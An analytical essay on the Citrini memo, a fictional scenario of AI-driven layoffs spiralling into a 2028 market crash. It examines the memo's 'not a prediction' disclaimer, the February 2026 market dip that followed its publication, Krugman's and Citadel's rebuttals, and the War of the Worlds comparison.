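The Citrini memo, dated 30 June 2028, opens on the morning that unemployment is reported at 10.2%, 0.3 points higher than expected. The memo describes a 38% fall in the S&P 500 from its peak near 8,000 in October 2026, which would take it to about 5,000.

In the story, companies at first raise their profits by laying off office workers whom AI can replace. Those workers then spend less, which hurts other companies, and these respond by buying more AI. Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) calls this an "intelligence displacement spiral" and reports that it then threatens private lenders and the $13 trillion home mortgage market.

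The disclaimer at the top of the memo, "a scenario, not a prediction", applied to the whole story, but one part of the story was about the present. According to the memo, the first layoffs "due to human obsolescence began in early 2026", which was when people were reading it. Readers could check that claim against the news, and if they believed it, they had some reason to think the rest of the story had already begun. A story told from a future date has to cover the present too, and readers can't tell from "not a prediction" whether its claims about the present are also invented.

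On Monday 23 February, the day after publication, the Dow Jones index fell about 800 points. That day, Invezz ran the headline "S&P 500 to drop 38% from 2026 highs by June 2028". In the article, Invezz wrote more cautiously that the economy "may" end up in the spiral and referred to a scenario, but people who read only the headline saw a forecast without the disclaimer.

Commentators were cautious about blaming the memo for the market's fall. Bloomberg went no further than suggesting that, perhaps for the first time, a story its authors had published themselves had helped to push the market down. It also noted that fears about AI had set off several waves of selling over the previous year. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, wrote that the memo might have played a role but that it is always hard to know why markets move on a given day.

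Any of several other pieces of bad news could have moved the market as much as a blog post could. The Supreme Court had just declared most of President Trump's tariffs illegal, and Trump had responded with steep new ones. The European Union had suspended consideration of its trade deal with the United States. According to Krugman, everyone was also worried that Trump would attack Iran.

Even if the memo caused the whole fall, it wouldn't follow that investors had taken it as a prediction. An 800-point fall was less than 2% of the Dow. If investors raise the probability of a 38% crash by 5 percentage points, and nothing else changes, their expected loss rises by 0.05 × 38%, or 1.9%. (The increase in probability needed to explain the fall would be somewhat larger, because the memo's 38% is measured from a peak that the market hadn't reached yet.) An investor who had never considered the scenario,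 read it, accepted that it wasn't a prediction and gave it a 5% chance would have had reason to sell at roughly the lower prices.

Some investors may have sold without changing their view of the economy. A trader who finds the memo silly but expects others to panic has a good reason to sell before they do. Prices are therefore even weaker evidence of what readers believed than a survey would be.

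An event study is the usual tool for separating a piece of news from everything else that happens on the same day. Economists estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, and then subtract that normal movement from what happened:

Abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here *a* and *b* are estimated from the company's past returns. If *a* is close to zero and *b* is 1.2, the company's shares would be expected to fall about 1.2% when the market falls 1%. If they fall 6% instead, the abnormal return is about −4.8%. For the Citrini memo, one could compare companies it names, such as DoorDash, with similar companies it doesn't. Larger abnormal falls among the named companies would be decent evidence that investors were reacting to the memo, unless those companies had other bad news that day.

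But an event study subtracts the market's overall movement, so it can't show whether the memo caused the 800-point fall. It also can't show what effect the disclaimer had. That would require knowing how far the market would have fallen if Citrini and Shah had published the same memo without its first paragraph. It might have fallen further, or it might have fallen less if the sober preface made the authors seem more trustworthy.

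### The economists' replies

The replies to the memo were better than the headlines. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reported on a rebuttal in which Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, criticized the memo for ignoring macroeconomic fundamentals. Krugman made a similar argument in more detail.

Krugman accepted that AI might wipe out some businesses quickly, as streaming wiped out video rental shops. In the memo, coding agents make it so easy to start a delivery app that dozens of new ones take DoorDash's drivers by passing on 90–95% of the delivery fee, and he thought something like this was possible. But he rejected the next step, from the disruption of industries to a general slump. He argued that people who lose their jobs or investments will spend less, but if AI makes production cheaper, prices fall and everyone else can afford more.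 He couldn't think of a case in which technological disruption had caused a financial and economic crisis. The technology boom of the 1990s brought a recession only when it ended.

Krugman allowed one exception. If the people and companies that lost out had large debts, they might have to cut spending by more than the winners increased theirs. He saw no evidence of that, but the memo's crisis spreads through mortgages and private credit, so it seems to depend on this exception. The disagreement is therefore narrower than either side's rhetoric suggests. It is about how much debt the losers would have and how quickly the winners would spend.

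Krugman disputed a causal step in the scenario, not the date of the layoffs, so "it's only a scenario" doesn't answer his objection. He read the disclaimer correctly in this respect.

Krugman was less accurate about the memo's contents. He wrote that the authors "didn't stress" the ways AI could replace workers and concentrated on businesses that act as middlemen. But the memo opens with the unemployment rate, and in Bloomberg's summary AI agents replace "vast swaths of white-collar jobs". If a Nobel laureate writing a reply got a different idea of the plot, ordinary readers who saw a clip of it probably did too.

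### Was it like *War of the Worlds*?

Krugman compared the episode with Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which CBS broadcast on 30 October 1938 in the style of a news report about a Martian invasion. According to Krugman, the programme included occasional reminders that it was a drama, but thousands of Americans panicked anyway, packing churches and fleeing their homes. If his account is accurate, the broadcast is a famous example of a disclaimer that failed.

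Historians have cast doubt on that story. In a 2013 article in *Slate*, the media scholars Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argued that hardly anyone had panicked. They cited a telephone survey of 5,000 households, made by a ratings service that night. Only 2% were listening to Welles, and none of those described the programme as news. Most of the audience was listening to a popular ventriloquist on another network. Newspapers built the story of a national panic from scattered anecdotes. Pooley and Socolow suggest that the newspapers did this because they were losing advertising to radio and were glad to show that it couldn't be trusted.

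The psychologist Hadley Cantril gave a higher estimate, concluding in 1940 that about six million people had heard the broadcast and at least a million had been frightened or disturbed. But he relied on a survey taken six weeks later, when people had already read about the panic, and his figure doesn't show how many listeners fled. A. Brad Schwartz, who read nearly 2,000 letters that listeners had sent to Welles and to the government, takes a position in between. He found that some people had been terrified but few had fled. Some of the frightened listeners believed that the Germans, rather than Martians, had attacked.

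The disclaimer in the 1938 radio play also failed in a different way. The announcer introduced the play at the start, and the next clear notice came around 40 minutes later, so people who tuned in between the two heard what sounded like news and nothing to correct it. In 2026, the people in a similar position were those who saw the Invezz headline, not the investors who read the memo from its first line. Listeners in 1938 could believe that Martians had landed in New Jersey, but nobody who read the memo in February 2026 and noticed that it was dated June 2028 could have mistaken it for news.

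Krugman's comparison works better as a point about the audience. Americans in 1938 had just been through a relapse of the Depression and could see a war coming, and he suggests that investors in 2026 were similarly anxious about the tariffs and Iran. That may explain why a speculative essay alarmed them. But the same worries could have made them sell that Monday even if Citrini had published nothing.
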